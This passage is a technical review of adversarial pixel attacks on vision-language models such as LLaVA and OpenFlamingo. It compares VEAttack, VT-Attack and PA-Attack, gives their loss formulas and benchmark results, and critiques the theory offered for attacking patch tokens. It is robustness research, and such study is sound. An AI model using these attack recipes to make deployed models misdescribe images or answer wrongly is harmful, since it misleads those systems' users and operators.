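In the same results, the patch-token attack was stronger on both tasks at every one of ViT-S's 12 layers except the second and fourth. The gap in classification was widest at layer 8, where accuracy was 64.1% after the class-token attack and 9.8% after the patch-token attack. From layer 5 to layer 9, attacking the patch tokens even moved the final class token further from its clean direction than attacking that layer's class token did. At layer 8, the final class token's similarity to its clean direction was 0.0 after the patch-token attack and 0.3 after the class-token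 attack.

A plausible reason is that the class token takes in more information from the patch tokens in each of the four layers after layer 8. Patch tokens that are mostly intact can restore part of what the class token has lost, while patch tokens changed by the attack add false information each time.

CLIP's own classifier offers a better test, since it is known to use only the class token. Mei and colleagues attacked CLIP-B/32, a smaller CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, and measured its accuracy on 12 classification datasets. The averages at 4/255 were:

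| Attack | Token | Loss | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 58.8 |
| $L_2$ attack | Class | Euclidean distance | 12.3 |
| VEAttack | Patch | Cosine similarity | 7.3 |
| Label-based attack | Class | Cross-entropy with the correct label | 1.3 |

The label-based attack is the strongest because it pushes the image away from the correct answer, but the attacker has to know the classes and the label. Of the two attacks that need no labels, VEAttack does more damage, even though its loss leaves out the class token, which CLIP uses. It reduces ImageNet accuracy to 4.7%, compared with 12.1% for the $L_2$ attack.

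Mei and colleagues present this as an advantage of patch tokens over class tokens, but the two attacks use different losses as well as different tokens. Changing only the loss made a large difference to the attack on LLaVA's patch tokens. A class-token attack with a cosine loss would separate the two effects, but the classification table doesn't include one.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the choice of token matters here. On LLaVA's captions at 4/255, the class-token attack scored 25.2 with Euclidean distance and 25.5 with cosine similarity, so the loss made almost no difference for that token. If the same is true of CLIP-B/32, most of VEAttack's lead comes from attacking the patch tokens. But this is a guess based on a different model and a task that doesn't use the class token directly.

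VEAttack's lead also shrinks at 8/255, where the averages are 4.1% for VEAttack and 5.6% for the $L_2$ attack. At that budget, the $L_2$ attack is slightly stronger on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes (12.7% against 13.8%), and on DTD, a set of textures (6.4% against 7.0%). The CIFAR-10 scores are weak evidence of which attack is better, because they are close to the 10% that guessing would give. Mei and colleagues quote a 93.0% reduction for VEAttack and 97.8% for the label-based attack, but VEAttack's figure is for 8/255 and the other is for 4/255. At 4/255, VEAttack's reduction is 87.6%.

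### Three vision-language models and five benchmarks

The main comparison by Mei and colleagues covers LLaVA-1.5 in its 7B and 13B sizes and OpenFlamingo-9B, all with a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder. Besides the $L_2$ attack, the baselines include a text-based attack, which lowers the similarity between the class token and the text vectors of the user's instructions, and MIX.Attack, which moves the image towards a mixture of unrelated text concepts in the space that CLIP's images and texts share. All three of these baselines work through the class token. Each cell gives the average over the three models at 2/255 and then at 4/255:

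| Benchmark | No attack | $L_2$ attack | Text-based attack | MIX.Attack | VEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (CIDEr) | 104.8 | 35.5 / 22.3 | 47.7 / 36.2 | 62.4 / 47.0 | 9.8 / 5.8 |
| Flickr30k (CIDEr) | 71.6 | 26.4 / 18.1 | 34.6 / 26.4 | 38.9 / 28.7 | 9.5 / 5.1 |
| TextVQA (accuracy) | 33.3 | 15.7 / 12.6 | 21.9 / 17.1 | 20.3 / 15.9 | 12.9 / 8.1 |
| VQAv2 (accuracy) | 66.2 | 48.6 / 44.8 | 53.4 / 51.1 | 53.0 / 50.6 | 39.5 / 36.3 |
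| POPE (F1) | 79.0 | 67.4 / 62.1 | 60.4 / 57.3 | 71.4 / 68.1 | 51.9 / 49.0 |

VEAttack has the lowest average score in every row. On both captioning sets, its score at 2/255 is lower than the score of any of these baselines at 4/255. MIX.Attack is the weakest on captions, despite running for 1,000 steps, ten times as many as VEAttack.

The paper's abstract reports that performance fell by 94.5% on captioning and 75.7% on visual question answering. These figures match the average reductions on COCO and TextVQA at 4/255. The corresponding reduction on VQAv2 is only 45%, so the abstract's question-answering figure comes from the dataset on which VEAttack did better.

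The attacks rank in the same order on caption metrics other than CIDEr. On LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255, BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, falls from 33.0 to 10.6 under the $L_2$ attack and 4.4 under VEAttack. SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in the captions, falls from 22.4 to 7.3 and 2.9. ROUGE-L, which measures shared words in the same order, falls less, from 56.6 to 36.7 and 30.7, possibly because many captions share ordinary phrases even when they describe different things.

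### Where VEAttack does not win

VT-Attack does more damage than VEAttack on VQAv2 at 4/255, reducing average accuracy to 26.5% compared with 36.3%. Both attacks target the encoder's patch tokens, though VT-Attack uses a more elaborate loss, so this result is not evidence for attacking the class token. VT-Attack's 1,000 steps don't fully explain its advantage. *PA-Attack* runs it for 150 steps, and VT-Attack still beats VEAttack on both LLaVA models (28.3% against 38.4% on the 7B model, and 27.6% against 37.6% on the 13B), though not on OpenFlamingo (39.5% against 32.8%). At 2/255, however, the 150-step VT-Attack is weaker than VEAttack on LLaVA-1.5-7B, where accuracy is 60.1% under VT-Attack and 42.9% under VEAttack.

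OpenFlamingo is also the model on which class-token attacks sometimes beat VEAttack. On TextVQA at 2/255, the $L_2$ attack lowers its accuracy to 9.2% and VEAttack only to 12.5%, though VEAttack is stronger at 4/255 (5.7% against 7.3%). On POPE, AttackVLM-ii is stronger at both budgets, lowering the F1 score to 53.3 and 48.1, compared with 60.6 and 59.6 for VEAttack.

The POPE result is hard to interpret because OpenFlamingo does badly on this test even without an attack. Its clean F1 score is 68.4 according to Mei and colleagues and 65.7 according to *PA-Attack*, about what a model can get by always answering "yes", which leaves little real performance for an attack to reduce. An attack could lower the score just by making the model answer "no" more often, and F1 alone is not enough to tell this from a real loss of visual information.

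Mei and colleagues' main table misprints AttackVLM-ii's average POPE scores over the three models as 49.3 and 45.0, repeating the averages from the VQAv2 row above. The individual POPE scores average 62.0 and 55.8. The misprint makes this class-token attack appear to beat VEAttack, which averages 51.9 and 49.0, on POPE overall, when it does so only on OpenFlamingo.

A wider problem is that Mei and colleagues measured clean performance on all the samples in each test but performance under attack on only 500 randomly chosen images. The percentage reductions therefore compare scores from different sets of images. Caption scores are even harder to compare, because CIDEr usually uses the human captions in the test set to calculate how distinctive a phrase is, so the same caption can score differently in a smaller set.

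This affects comparisons between attacks less, since each attack has a sample of the same size. Chance still matters when the scores are close, because an accuracy of around 40% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two percentage points. VEAttack's lead on captions is much larger than that, but its lead over the $L_2$ attack on VQAv2 with OpenFlamingo at 4/255 (32.8% against 34.1%) could be due to chance. In the ablation, the difference of about 3.5 points between the patch-token and combined attacks on VQAv2 is also less certain than the corresponding difference on captions.

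### Models with other encoders

To find out whether the advantage extends beyond CLIP, Mei and colleagues attacked two further vision-language models at 8/255 with 100 steps. MiniGPT-4 uses the vision encoder of BLIP-2, an earlier vision-language model, and mPLUG-Owl2 has a visual encoder of its own. Their table gives these CIDEr scores on COCO:

| Attack | MiniGPT-4 | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 139.2 |
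| AttackVLM-ii (class token) | 5.4 | 71.6 |
| VT-Attack | 54.9 | 59.8 |
| VEAttack | 10.0 | 40.4 |

The text accompanying the table gives different scores, with MiniGPT-4 at 13.7 after VEAttack and 24.8 after VT-Attack, and mPLUG-Owl2 at 65.1 after VEAttack. It also says that VEAttack consistently outperforms the baselines, but in the table the class-token attack has the lower CIDEr score on MiniGPT-4.

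On MiniGPT-4, the other caption measures give mixed results about which attack is stronger. VEAttack is stronger by BLEU-4, SPICE and METEOR (another measure of word overlap), while AttackVLM-ii is slightly stronger by ROUGE-L. The table also lists 5.4 as both the CIDEr and SPICE score for AttackVLM-ii, which may be a copying error.

On mPLUG-Owl2, VEAttack is the strongest of the three attacks on all five measures in the table. But if the CIDEr score of 65.1 given in the text is correct, VEAttack is weaker on that measure than VT-Attack (59.8) and only slightly stronger than the class-token attack (71.6). Until someone reruns these tests, the evidence for preferring patch tokens in vision-language models comes mainly from models with a CLIP encoder.

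## Why attacking patch tokens works: the theory and its assumptions

Mei and colleagues support VEAttack with two propositions. Proposition 1 is that any change in the patch tokens also changes the vectors that reach the language model. Proposition 2 is that a change aimed at the class token reaches the patch tokens only weakly. Proposition 1 is correct for a linear projector but proves less than it may seem to, and the proof of Proposition 2 depends on assumptions that real encoders do not meet.

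### Proposition 1: from the patch tokens to the language model

Suppose the projector is a single matrix $W$ that turns a patch token of 1,024 numbers into a vector of 4,096 numbers for the language model. If an attack changes patch token $i$ by $\Delta z_i$, the projected vector changes by $\Delta z_i W$. A constant term in the projector would not affect this change, because it is the same before and after the attack.

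The smallest singular value of $W$, written $\sigma_{\min}$, is the smallest factor by which $W$ can multiply the length of a patch token or of a change in one. Each projected change is therefore at least $\sigma_{\min}$ times as long as the original change. Squaring these lengths and adding them up over all the patches gives Proposition 1:

$$\|\Delta z_m\|_F \;\ge\; \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z_v\|_F$$

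Here $\Delta z_v$ is the change in all the patch tokens together and $\Delta z_m$ is the change in all the projected vectors. The Frobenius norm, $\|\cdot\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Mei and colleagues measured a smallest singular value of about 0.597 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A linear projector with that smallest singular value would turn a change with norm 100 in the patch tokens into a change with norm at least 59.7 in the language model's input.

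VEAttack's loss controls the angle by which a token turns, and this angle sets a minimum for the distance the token moves, which is what the proposition starts from. Turning a token by an angle $\theta$ of up to 90 degrees moves it by at least $\sin\theta$ times its clean length. If the cosine similarity falls to zero, the token has moved by at least its full clean length, and the projected vector has moved by at least 0.597 times the token's clean length.

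The bound requires $\sigma_{\min}$ to be above zero. Otherwise the projector would erase changes in some directions, and an attack could use its budget on changes that never reach the language model. Mei and colleagues argue that a value of zero is unlikely because the projector has more outputs than inputs and its training encourages it to preserve the information in the tokens.

However, changing the language model's input does not always change its output. Mei and colleagues show a failed attack in which LLaVA still correctly answered a question about the brand of a monitor. The proposition applied to that image too, because the attack had changed the patch tokens.

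The figure of 0.597 is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the projector amplifies other changes. If the projector multiplied ordinary differences between images by 6 and the attack's changes by 0.6, it would make the attack ten times weaker relative to those differences. The bound also applies equally to random noise and to an attack on the class token, as long as the patch tokens change by the same amount.

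### LLaVA-1.5's projector is not linear

Mei and colleagues state Proposition 1 for a linear projector, like the one in the original LLaVA, but they ran their experiments on LLaVA-1.5, whose projector is a two-layer network. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), which builds on LLaVA-1.5, describes a GELU function in that network. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into almost zero.

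The GELU inside the projector can erase a change made by an attack. If an attack moves one of GELU's inputs from −4 to −6, the output changes by only about 0.0001. Inputs of −0.5 and −1.05 also give nearly the same output. The singular values of the two matrices are therefore not enough to prove a lower bound for the whole projector. Mei and colleagues do not say which of the two matrices has the smallest singular value of 0.597.

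This probably matters little in practice. Each patch token affects thousands of numbers inside the projector, and an attack is unlikely to move all of them only where GELU is flat. A researcher could test this expectation by passing clean and attacked tokens through the projector and comparing the results.

Some vision-language models use a resampler, which condenses the patch tokens into a smaller number of vectors. Liu and colleagues list MiniGPT-4 among them. If the condensed vectors contain fewer numbers in total than the patch tokens, some different sets of patch tokens must give the same output, so no bound like Proposition 1 can hold. VEAttack still severely degraded MiniGPT-4's captions, so the attack can succeed without such a bound.

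### Proposition 2: from the class token to the patch tokens

Proposition 2 compares an attack on the class token with an attack on the patch tokens. The proof uses a simplified layer in which each token's output is its input plus a weighted average of all the tokens' value vectors. The layer has $n$ patch tokens and one class token, and each attention weight is about $1/(n+1)$. The value matrix multiplies a vector's length by at most $\sigma_V$, which Mei and colleagues assume is close to 1.

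Suppose the attacker wants to change the class token after the last layer by a vector of length $d$. The proof passes this change back one layer and then forward again:

1. The residual connection passes a change of about $d$ back to the class token in the layer below.
2. Attention passes a much smaller change, at most $\sigma_V d/(n+1)$, back to each patch token in that layer.
3. On the way forward, each patch token takes in part of the class token's change through attention. This adds at most about $\sigma_V d/(n+1)$.
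4. Each patch token also takes in the small changes of all $n$ patch tokens through attention, which together add at most about $\sigma_V^2 d/(n+1)$.
5. Finally, each patch token keeps its own small change from step 2 through the residual connection, at most $\sigma_V d/(n+1)$.

The last three amounts add up to $(2\sigma_V+\sigma_V^2)\,d/(n+1)$ for one patch token. For $n$ tokens that each change by this much, the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{n}$ times as large, which gives approximately

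$$\frac{\|\Delta z_v\|_F}{\|\Delta z_{cls}\|_2} \;\le\; \frac{2\sigma_V+\sigma_V^2}{\sqrt{n}} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\text{when } \sigma_V \approx 1$$

Mei and colleagues write the numerator as $3+\epsilon_V$ and say that $\epsilon_V$ is much smaller than 1. But they also measured the norm of the value matrix in the encoder's last layer as 1.23. With that value, the numerator is $2 \times 1.23 + 1.23^2 = 3.97$, so $\epsilon_V$ is 0.97 even if attention is perfectly uniform. The bound is then about a third higher:

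| Patches | Bound with $\sigma_V = 1$ | Bound with $\sigma_V = 1.23$ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (224 × 224 pixels) | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 576 (336 × 336 pixels, as in LLaVA-1.5) | 0.13 | 0.17 |

If the rest of the proof were sound, a class-token attack would still change the patch tokens at most a quarter as much as it changes the class token. The other assumptions cause more serious problems.

### Attention is not uniform

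Mei and colleagues allow each attention weight to exceed the uniform value by a small fraction, $\delta_A$. The numerator of the bound then becomes $2s+s^2$, where $s=(1+\delta_A)\sigma_V$. For 576 patches, the bound reaches 1 when $s$ is 4. With the measured $\sigma_V$ of 1.23, this happens when the largest allowed weight is 3.25 times the uniform weight, or about 0.56% of a token's attention. Above that weight, the proof no longer shows that the patch tokens change less than the class token.

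Real attention is often much less even. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found sharp peaks in the attention maps of DeiT-III, OpenCLIP (an open-source reimplementation of CLIP's training) and DINOv2, but not in those of the original DINO. The maps show the class token's attention to each patch in the last layer, the same layer that the proof considers. The original CLIP encoder may differ from OpenCLIP, but Mei and colleagues give no measurement of how uniform its attention is.

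Peaks in attention loosen the bound and also let a few patches carry a change from the class token to all the other patches. Suppose the class token and every patch token each place 10% of their attention on the same patch, and $\sigma_V$ is 1. The backward step then gives that patch a change of $0.1d$, and each patch token receives 10% of this, or $0.01d$, in the forward pass. Over 576 tokens, the combined change is $\sqrt{576} \times 0.01d = 0.24d$. This patch alone contributes almost twice the proposition's bound of $0.13d$ for all routes combined.

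The proof also keeps the attention weights fixed while the tokens change. In a real encoder, an attack might change the class token mainly by redirecting its attention. This would favour the proposition's conclusion, so the simplification does not always make the bound too low.

The simplified layer also leaves out the normalisation before attention and the small network that processes each token separately. A linear approximation of a full layer would include both, but it would be accurate only for small changes to the tokens. VEAttack often changes them enough to make LLaVA describe a different scene.

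### Where the class token's change comes from

In step 1 of the proof, nearly all of the change goes to the class token in the layer below. But the attacker can change only pixels, and the class token's initial value does not depend on them, so the class token can change only through patch tokens that have already changed. Step 1 would therefore be impossible in a one-layer network.

In a deeper network, the class token can change before the last layer, but only after the patch tokens that affect it have changed. Mei and colleagues assume that a change keeps the same overall size as it passes through the earlier layers. In their proof, they do not trace the change back to the pixels or calculate how a pixel change affects the patch tokens on its way to the class token.

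Applying the proof's assumption of uniform attention to every layer gives the opposite result. With exactly uniform weights, every token receives the same average in each layer, so each layer adds the same vector to the class token and to every patch token. If these additions change the class token by a total of $S$, they also change every patch token by $S$. Each patch token also changes because of its own pixels. Unless the two changes partly cancel, the 576 patch tokens together change by at least $\sqrt{576}=24$ times as much as the class token, while the proposition allows only 0.13 times as much.

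Real encoders do not have uniform attention throughout, so 24 is no more reliable an estimate than 0.13. But the calculation shows that the result depends heavily on how the proof treats the earlier layers. Attacks on the class token also make LLaVA's captions much worse, which suggests that these attacks can change the patch tokens a lot.

### Equal token changes do not mean equal pixel budgets

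Mei and colleagues compare the two attacks by assuming that they cause the "same degree of perturbation". In the proof, this means that one attack moves the class token by a length $d$, while the other moves all the patch tokens by a combined length of $d$. If there are 576 patch tokens and all move equally far, each moves by $d/24$. Much of the $\sqrt{n}$ in the result comes from comparing the length of one vector with the combined length of several hundred.

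An attacker has a limit on pixel changes, not on token changes, so a budget of 4/255 need not move the class token and the full set of patch tokens by the same total amount. The proposition does not address the relevant comparison, which is how much the patch tokens change under each attack with the same pixel budget.

The last step of the proof, which adds the projector, has a gap. Let $a$ be the size of the change in the patch tokens under the class-token attack and $b$ the size of the change under the patch-token attack. After a linear projector, these changes are at least $\sigma_{\min}a$ and $\sigma_{\min}b$. Mei and colleagues divide the first lower bound by the second and get $a/b$. They call this a ratio of lower bounds in the proof, but in the proposition they present it as a limit on the ratio of the actual changes, which does not follow.

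A valid limit needs the largest possible value of the first change and the smallest possible value of the second:

$$\frac{\|\Delta z_m\|_F \text{ (class-token attack)}}{\|\Delta z_m\|_F \text{ (patch-token attack)}} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

The extra factor, $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, is the projector's condition number, which measures how unevenly the projector stretches different directions. Suppose the singular values range from 0.6 to 6. If a class-token attack changes the patch tokens by 0.125 in the most amplified direction, the language model's input changes by 0.75. If a patch-token attack changes them by 1 in the least amplified direction, the input changes by only 0.6, so the class-token attack would have the larger effect.

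Mei and colleagues do not report the largest singular value. The smallest is 0.597, so a largest value of 4.8 would be enough to raise the limit from 0.125 to 1.

### Measured changes in the features

Mei and colleagues also attacked images with several pixel budgets and directly measured how much the patch tokens and the projected vectors changed. These measurements are stronger evidence than Proposition 2. Larger budgets changed both more. Under the same budgets, attacking the class token changed both significantly less than attacking the patch tokens did.

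This comparison needs no assumption about attention, earlier layers or the projector. It includes the nonlinear projector if Mei and colleagues took the measurements on LLaVA-1.5, where they measured the two matrix norms. However, an attack designed to change the patch tokens should change them more than an attack with a different target.

The measurements also don't confirm that the class-token attack weakens in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. A good test would compare the 224-pixel and 336-pixel versions of CLIP's ViT-L/14, which have different numbers of patches. If the formula is right, the bound for the 336-pixel version should be two-thirds of the bound for the 224-pixel version.

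A large total change to the patch tokens does not always have a large effect on the model's answer, because the effect may depend on which tokens change. In a conference poster on their later PA-Attack, Mei, Wang and colleagues report that many tokens are redundant and that a few dominate the encoder attack.

Mei and colleagues also compared VEAttack with M-Attack, a black-box attack that makes larger pixel changes so that its images work on unfamiliar models. On 500 images, the average Euclidean distance between clean and attacked pixels was 4.39 for VEAttack and 15.34 for M-Attack. VEAttack still changed the CLIP features more, lowering their cosine similarity to the clean features to 0.44, compared with 0.55 for M-Attack. The direction of a pixel change can apparently matter more than its size, but the test favours VEAttack because it measures features from the type of encoder that VEAttack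 attacks directly.

The researchers call this similarity a "CLIP Score", a name usually given to scores computed from CLIP's final image vector, which comes from the class token. If they used that vector, the result also shows that attacking the patch tokens changes the class token considerably, which would fit VEAttack's success against CLIP's own classifier.

### Changes that the class token averages away

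A simpler explanation for the advantage of patch tokens is that a loss on the class token misses many harmful changes. In each attention head, the class token takes in a weighted average of the patch tokens' value vectors. If two patches have equal weight and an attack changes one value vector by $+u$ and the other by $-u$, the average stays the same, so the class token does not change. LLaVA, however, receives both altered patch tokens.

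Many changes to the patch tokens can largely cancel in the averages taken by the class token's attention heads. In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the patch tokens contain $576 \times 1{,}024 = 589{,}824$ numbers, while the class token contains 1,024. The class token's 16 heads take different averages, which makes exact cancellation harder, but 16 averages still can't preserve all the information in 576 tokens. An attack on the patch tokens can use these changes, but they don't help an attack on the class token.

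This explanation doesn't require uniform attention or a linear projector. It would also be easy to test. A researcher could split the change in the patch tokens into the part that affects the class token and the part that cancels out, then give LLaVA tokens with only one part altered. If the explanation is right, the part that cancels out should cause much of the damage.

### Which tokens the training covers

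Another possible explanation is that an encoder's patch tokens are fragile if its training loss does not cover them. CLIP's loss leaves out the final patch tokens, whereas one of DINOv2's losses covers them. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) compares DINO, DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, and notes that only DINOv2 has a loss for masked patches.

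The attack results give this idea little support, since attacking the patch tokens was also very effective on DINOv2. A loss for masked patches teaches the encoder to infer missing content from the surroundings, but not to keep its output stable when someone chooses small pixel changes to disrupt it.

CLIP's training neglects the patch tokens output by the last layer more than those output by the second-to-last layer, which affect the loss because the class token takes information from them in the last layer. LLaVA uses these second-to-last-layer tokens, so its patch tokens have received some training, but only for what they contribute to the class token. A fair test of the explanation would compare two encoders that differ only in whether their training included a loss on the patch tokens.

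The choice of layer also affects Proposition 2, whose proof takes both the class token and the patch tokens from the last layer. If an attack targets the class token in the last layer but LLaVA uses patch tokens from the layer before, only the backward half of the proof applies. The bound then falls to about $\sigma_V/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.05 for 576 patches and the measured $\sigma_V$ of 1.23. This correction favours Mei and colleagues' conclusion, but it does not explain how the change reached the class token from the pixels.

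### Patch tokens that store global information

Large encoders reuse some patch tokens for global information, and these tokens have unusually large norms. Darcet and colleagues found that about 2% of the patch tokens in the largest DINOv2 model have norms roughly ten times as large as the others. These high-norm tokens appear mostly in uniform areas such as backgrounds, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours, so its local content is redundant.

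To find out what high-norm tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to recover different kinds of information from a single token. A model given an ordinary patch token identified its position in the image 41.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for a high-norm token. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. But they were much better for classifying the whole image, especially when the classes were similar to one another:

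| Token used for classification | ImageNet | Aircraft models | Car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch token | 65.8% | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| High-norm patch token | 69.0% | 79.1% | 85.2% |
| Class token | 86.0% | 87.3% | 91.5% |

A system that ignores the class token can therefore still get a summary of the image from a few patch tokens. An attack on all the patch tokens can damage this summary along with the local detail, which may help explain why such attacks also affect tasks that depend on the image as a whole.

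However, high-norm tokens cannot be the main reason that attacking patch tokens is more effective. Darcet and colleagues found them only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, from Large upwards, but Pulfer and colleagues saw a clear advantage for patch-token attacks in Small and Base, which are both smaller than Large.

Model size does not reliably predict whether other encoders produce high-norm tokens. Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the earlier analysis and found such tokens in DeiT-III Small and OpenCLIP Base, but not in DINOv2 Base. They also found that a patch can attract unusually high attention without having a high-norm token. In DINOv2 Large, for example, a strong peak in the attention map did not correspond to a high-norm token. The assumption of uniform attention can therefore fail even where token norms look typical.

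High-norm tokens also make an attack harder to measure. If 2% of the patch tokens are ten times as long as the rest, they account for about two-thirds of the total squared length. The Frobenius norm in both propositions could then mostly reflect changes in a few tokens. The same imbalance may contribute to the Euclidean loss's weak results in VEAttack's ablation.

Cosine similarity gives every token the same weight in the average, but high-norm tokens cause a different problem. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) discusses an earlier finding that these tokens point in almost the same direction in different images, and shows that they still contain information specific to each image. An attack could change that information while the raw cosine similarity stayed close to 1, as in the earlier example of tokens with a large common component. VEAttack's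 loss would then barely reward the change, even if these tokens mattered to the language model.

Darcet and colleagues eliminated the high-norm patch tokens in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III by adding registers, which are extra learned tokens that the encoder can use for storage and discards at the end. Performance stayed about the same or improved on most tests. Attacking matched encoders with and without registers would show how much high-norm tokens contribute to the attack's success, and whether patch tokens become a less effective target once they no longer have to store global information.

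## Choosing which patch tokens to attack and in which direction

VEAttack treats all patch tokens alike and only pushes them away from their clean values. An attacker may do better by focusing on the tokens the language model relies on most, or by choosing where to move the tokens. VT-Attack (2024) adds more reference points to push the tokens away from. PA-Attack (CVPR 2026) also pushes them towards a target and weights some tokens more than others.

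### How many patch tokens a model needs

*PA-Attack* masked a growing share of a vision-language model's patch tokens and found that the model kept much of its performance with half of them gone. The model performed better when the remaining tokens were those that received the most attention from the class token than when they were chosen at random.

*Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) reviews several methods that speed up models by discarding tokens, without any retraining. One ranks tokens by the class token's attention and retains 90% of the original performance after discarding 95% of the tokens, which would leave about 29 of the 576 tokens in LLaVA-1.5. Another, DivPrune, keeps tokens that differ from one another as much as possible and retains up to 90% of performance after discarding 80% of the tokens.

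PA-Attack concludes that attacking all the tokens wastes effort on redundant ones. This does not quite follow, because a token that the model could do without may still cause errors once an attack has changed it. Unlike a discarded token, it stays in the input and contributes false information. Redundancy can also work against an attacker who concentrates on a few tokens, because the same information may survive in the others.

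The plain attack already concentrates on a few token positions. The researchers regard this as a kind of overfitting, in which the attack changes some attributes of the image and leaves others alone. In one of their examples, the class-token attack AttackVLM-ii changed parts of a caption, but the caption still mentioned a man walking, so the model answered correctly when asked whether someone was crossing the street. After PA-Attack, the model described a clock and got the question wrong.

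### VT-Attack: three things to move away from

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Break the Visual Perception*, built VT-Attack from three losses, which the attacker adds together and maximises with PGD:

$$L_{\text{feature}}=\sum_i D(\tilde z_i, z_i),\qquad L_{\text{relation}}=\sum_i D(\tilde z_i, c_{k(i)}),\qquad L_{\text{semantics}}=\frac{1}{1+\cos(\tilde z_{cls},\, t)}$$

The feature loss pushes each patch token $\tilde z_i$ away from its clean value $z_i$. The difference $D$ is either mean squared error or KL divergence.

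For the relation loss, the attacker first groups the clean tokens with K-means clustering, which tends to put tokens from the same object or region together. The loss then pushes each token away from $c_{k(i)}$, the centre of its clean cluster. Wang and colleagues added it because a token can move far from its own clean value and still be close to the centre of its cluster. A two-dimensional plot of one attacked image showed such tokens after an attack with the feature loss alone.

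The semantics loss instead lowers the cosine similarity between the class token and $t$, the text encoder's vector for a caption of the image. The full VT-Attack therefore needs a caption and a text encoder, and it attacks the class token as well as the patch tokens.

The first two losses overlap more than their names suggest. With squared error, their sum for one token is

$$\|\tilde z-z\|^2+\|\tilde z-c\|^2 = 2\left\|\tilde z-\tfrac{z+c}{2}\right\|^2+\tfrac12\|z-c\|^2$$

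The last term is constant, so using both losses is the same as pushing the token away from the midpoint between its clean value and its cluster centre. The relation loss also doesn't measure relations between attacked tokens. It would rise if an attack moved a whole cluster a long way in one direction, even if the distances between the tokens stayed the same.

Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet validation images at 8/255, with 1,000 steps of 1/255 from a noisy start. They measured the damage with a CLIP score, which compares the clean image with the caption that the model writes after the attack. Lower scores mean a stronger attack, though even an unrelated caption scores well above zero. For Otter, another vision-language model, they also checked by hand how often the attack led to a wrong answer:

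| Losses in the attack | LLaVA, CLIP score | OpenFlamingo, CLIP score | InstructBLIP, CLIP score | Otter, wrong captions | Otter, wrong answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 31.94 | 31.95 | 31.07 | – | – |
| Semantics | 22.81 | 19.10 | 20.52 | 86.0% | 31.5% |
| Feature | 20.83 | 17.98 | 20.45 | 88.4% | 69.8% |
| Relation | 20.58 | 17.84 | 20.82 | 89.2% | 71.1% |
| Feature and relation | 20.55 | 17.41 | 20.31 | 89.8% | 72.3% |
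| All three | 20.33 | 17.48 | 20.47 | 91.4% | 71.5% |

Either patch-token loss alone accounts for most of the attack's effect. On LLaVA, adding the feature loss to the relation loss lowers the score by only another 0.03, as expected given how much the two losses overlap. The semantics loss helps on some models and slightly weakens the attack on others. Wang and colleagues defend it on the grounds that the other two losses succeed less often on images with many objects, while the semantics loss is about equally effective on simple and complex images.

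The losses differ most clearly on the general questions, such as whether the image contains a mobile phone. The semantics loss, which acts on the class token, caused wrong answers 31.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the feature loss.

VT-Attack also sometimes stopped LLaVA from producing sensible language. Given an attacked photograph of a hummingbird, the model repeated "the question". An attacked image in the input could also make it fail to answer an unrelated question, "What is artificial intelligence?" Wang and colleagues suspect that LLaVA is more sensitive than other models because its projector is simple.

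In later tests, VT-Attack was much weaker at smaller perturbation budgets. When Mei and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the CIDEr caption score was 12.2 at 4/255 but 50.8 at 2/255, where VEAttack lowered the score to 10.8. *PA-Attack* ran VT-Attack for 150 steps and reported scores of 29.5 at 4/255 and 66.8 at 2/255.

The choice of $D$ may explain part of this. When Mei and colleagues used KL divergence in VEAttack, the attack, like VT-Attack, was weak at 2/255 and strong on VQAv2 at 4/255, the one benchmark on which VT-Attack clearly beats VEAttack. They do not report which version of $D$ they used for VT-Attack.

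### PA-Attack: a prototype to move towards

PA-Attack keeps VEAttack's cosine loss and adds a destination, which the researchers call a prototype. The attacker prepares a set of prototypes once for each encoder:

1. Run 3,000 randomly chosen COCO images, none of them from the test set, through the encoder and store their patch tokens.
2. Use principal component analysis (PCA) to compress each image's tokens from 262,144 numbers (for a 224-pixel image) to 1,024.
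3. Group the compressed images into 20 clusters with K-means.
4. For each cluster, average the original tokens of its images, one patch position at a time. The result is a prototype with a token for every patch.

A prototype is thus the average of about 150 images. To attack a particular image, the attacker picks the prototype with the lowest cosine similarity to the image's clean tokens and then maximises

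$$L=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[-\cos(z_j,\tilde z_j)+\lambda\cos(\tilde z_j,p_j)\Big]$$

where $p_j$ is the prototype's token at position $j$. The first term moves each token away from its clean value and the second moves it towards the prototype. The weight $\lambda$ is 1.

With $\lambda=1$, the loss for a token is highest when the attacked token points along $\hat p-\hat z$, where $\hat z$ and $\hat p$ are the clean token and the prototype token scaled to length one. VEAttack's loss is highest when the attacked token points along $-\hat z$, opposite the clean token. If the prototype has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the clean token, the attacked token that maximizes the prototype-based loss has a similarity of −0.5 to the clean token and 0.5 to the prototype.

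The second term also provides a direction from the start, because its gradient, unlike that of VEAttack's loss, is generally not zero at the clean image. This may explain why the prototype is what the researchers call a "stable" guide, but they did not test this.

They did test different destinations, and the exact choice of prototype turned out to matter little. The table shows the percentage reduction in LLaVA-1.5-7B's scores at 4/255:

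| Destination | COCO | Flickr30k | VQAv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most similar single image | 64.6 | 86.2 | 33.4 | 61.4 |
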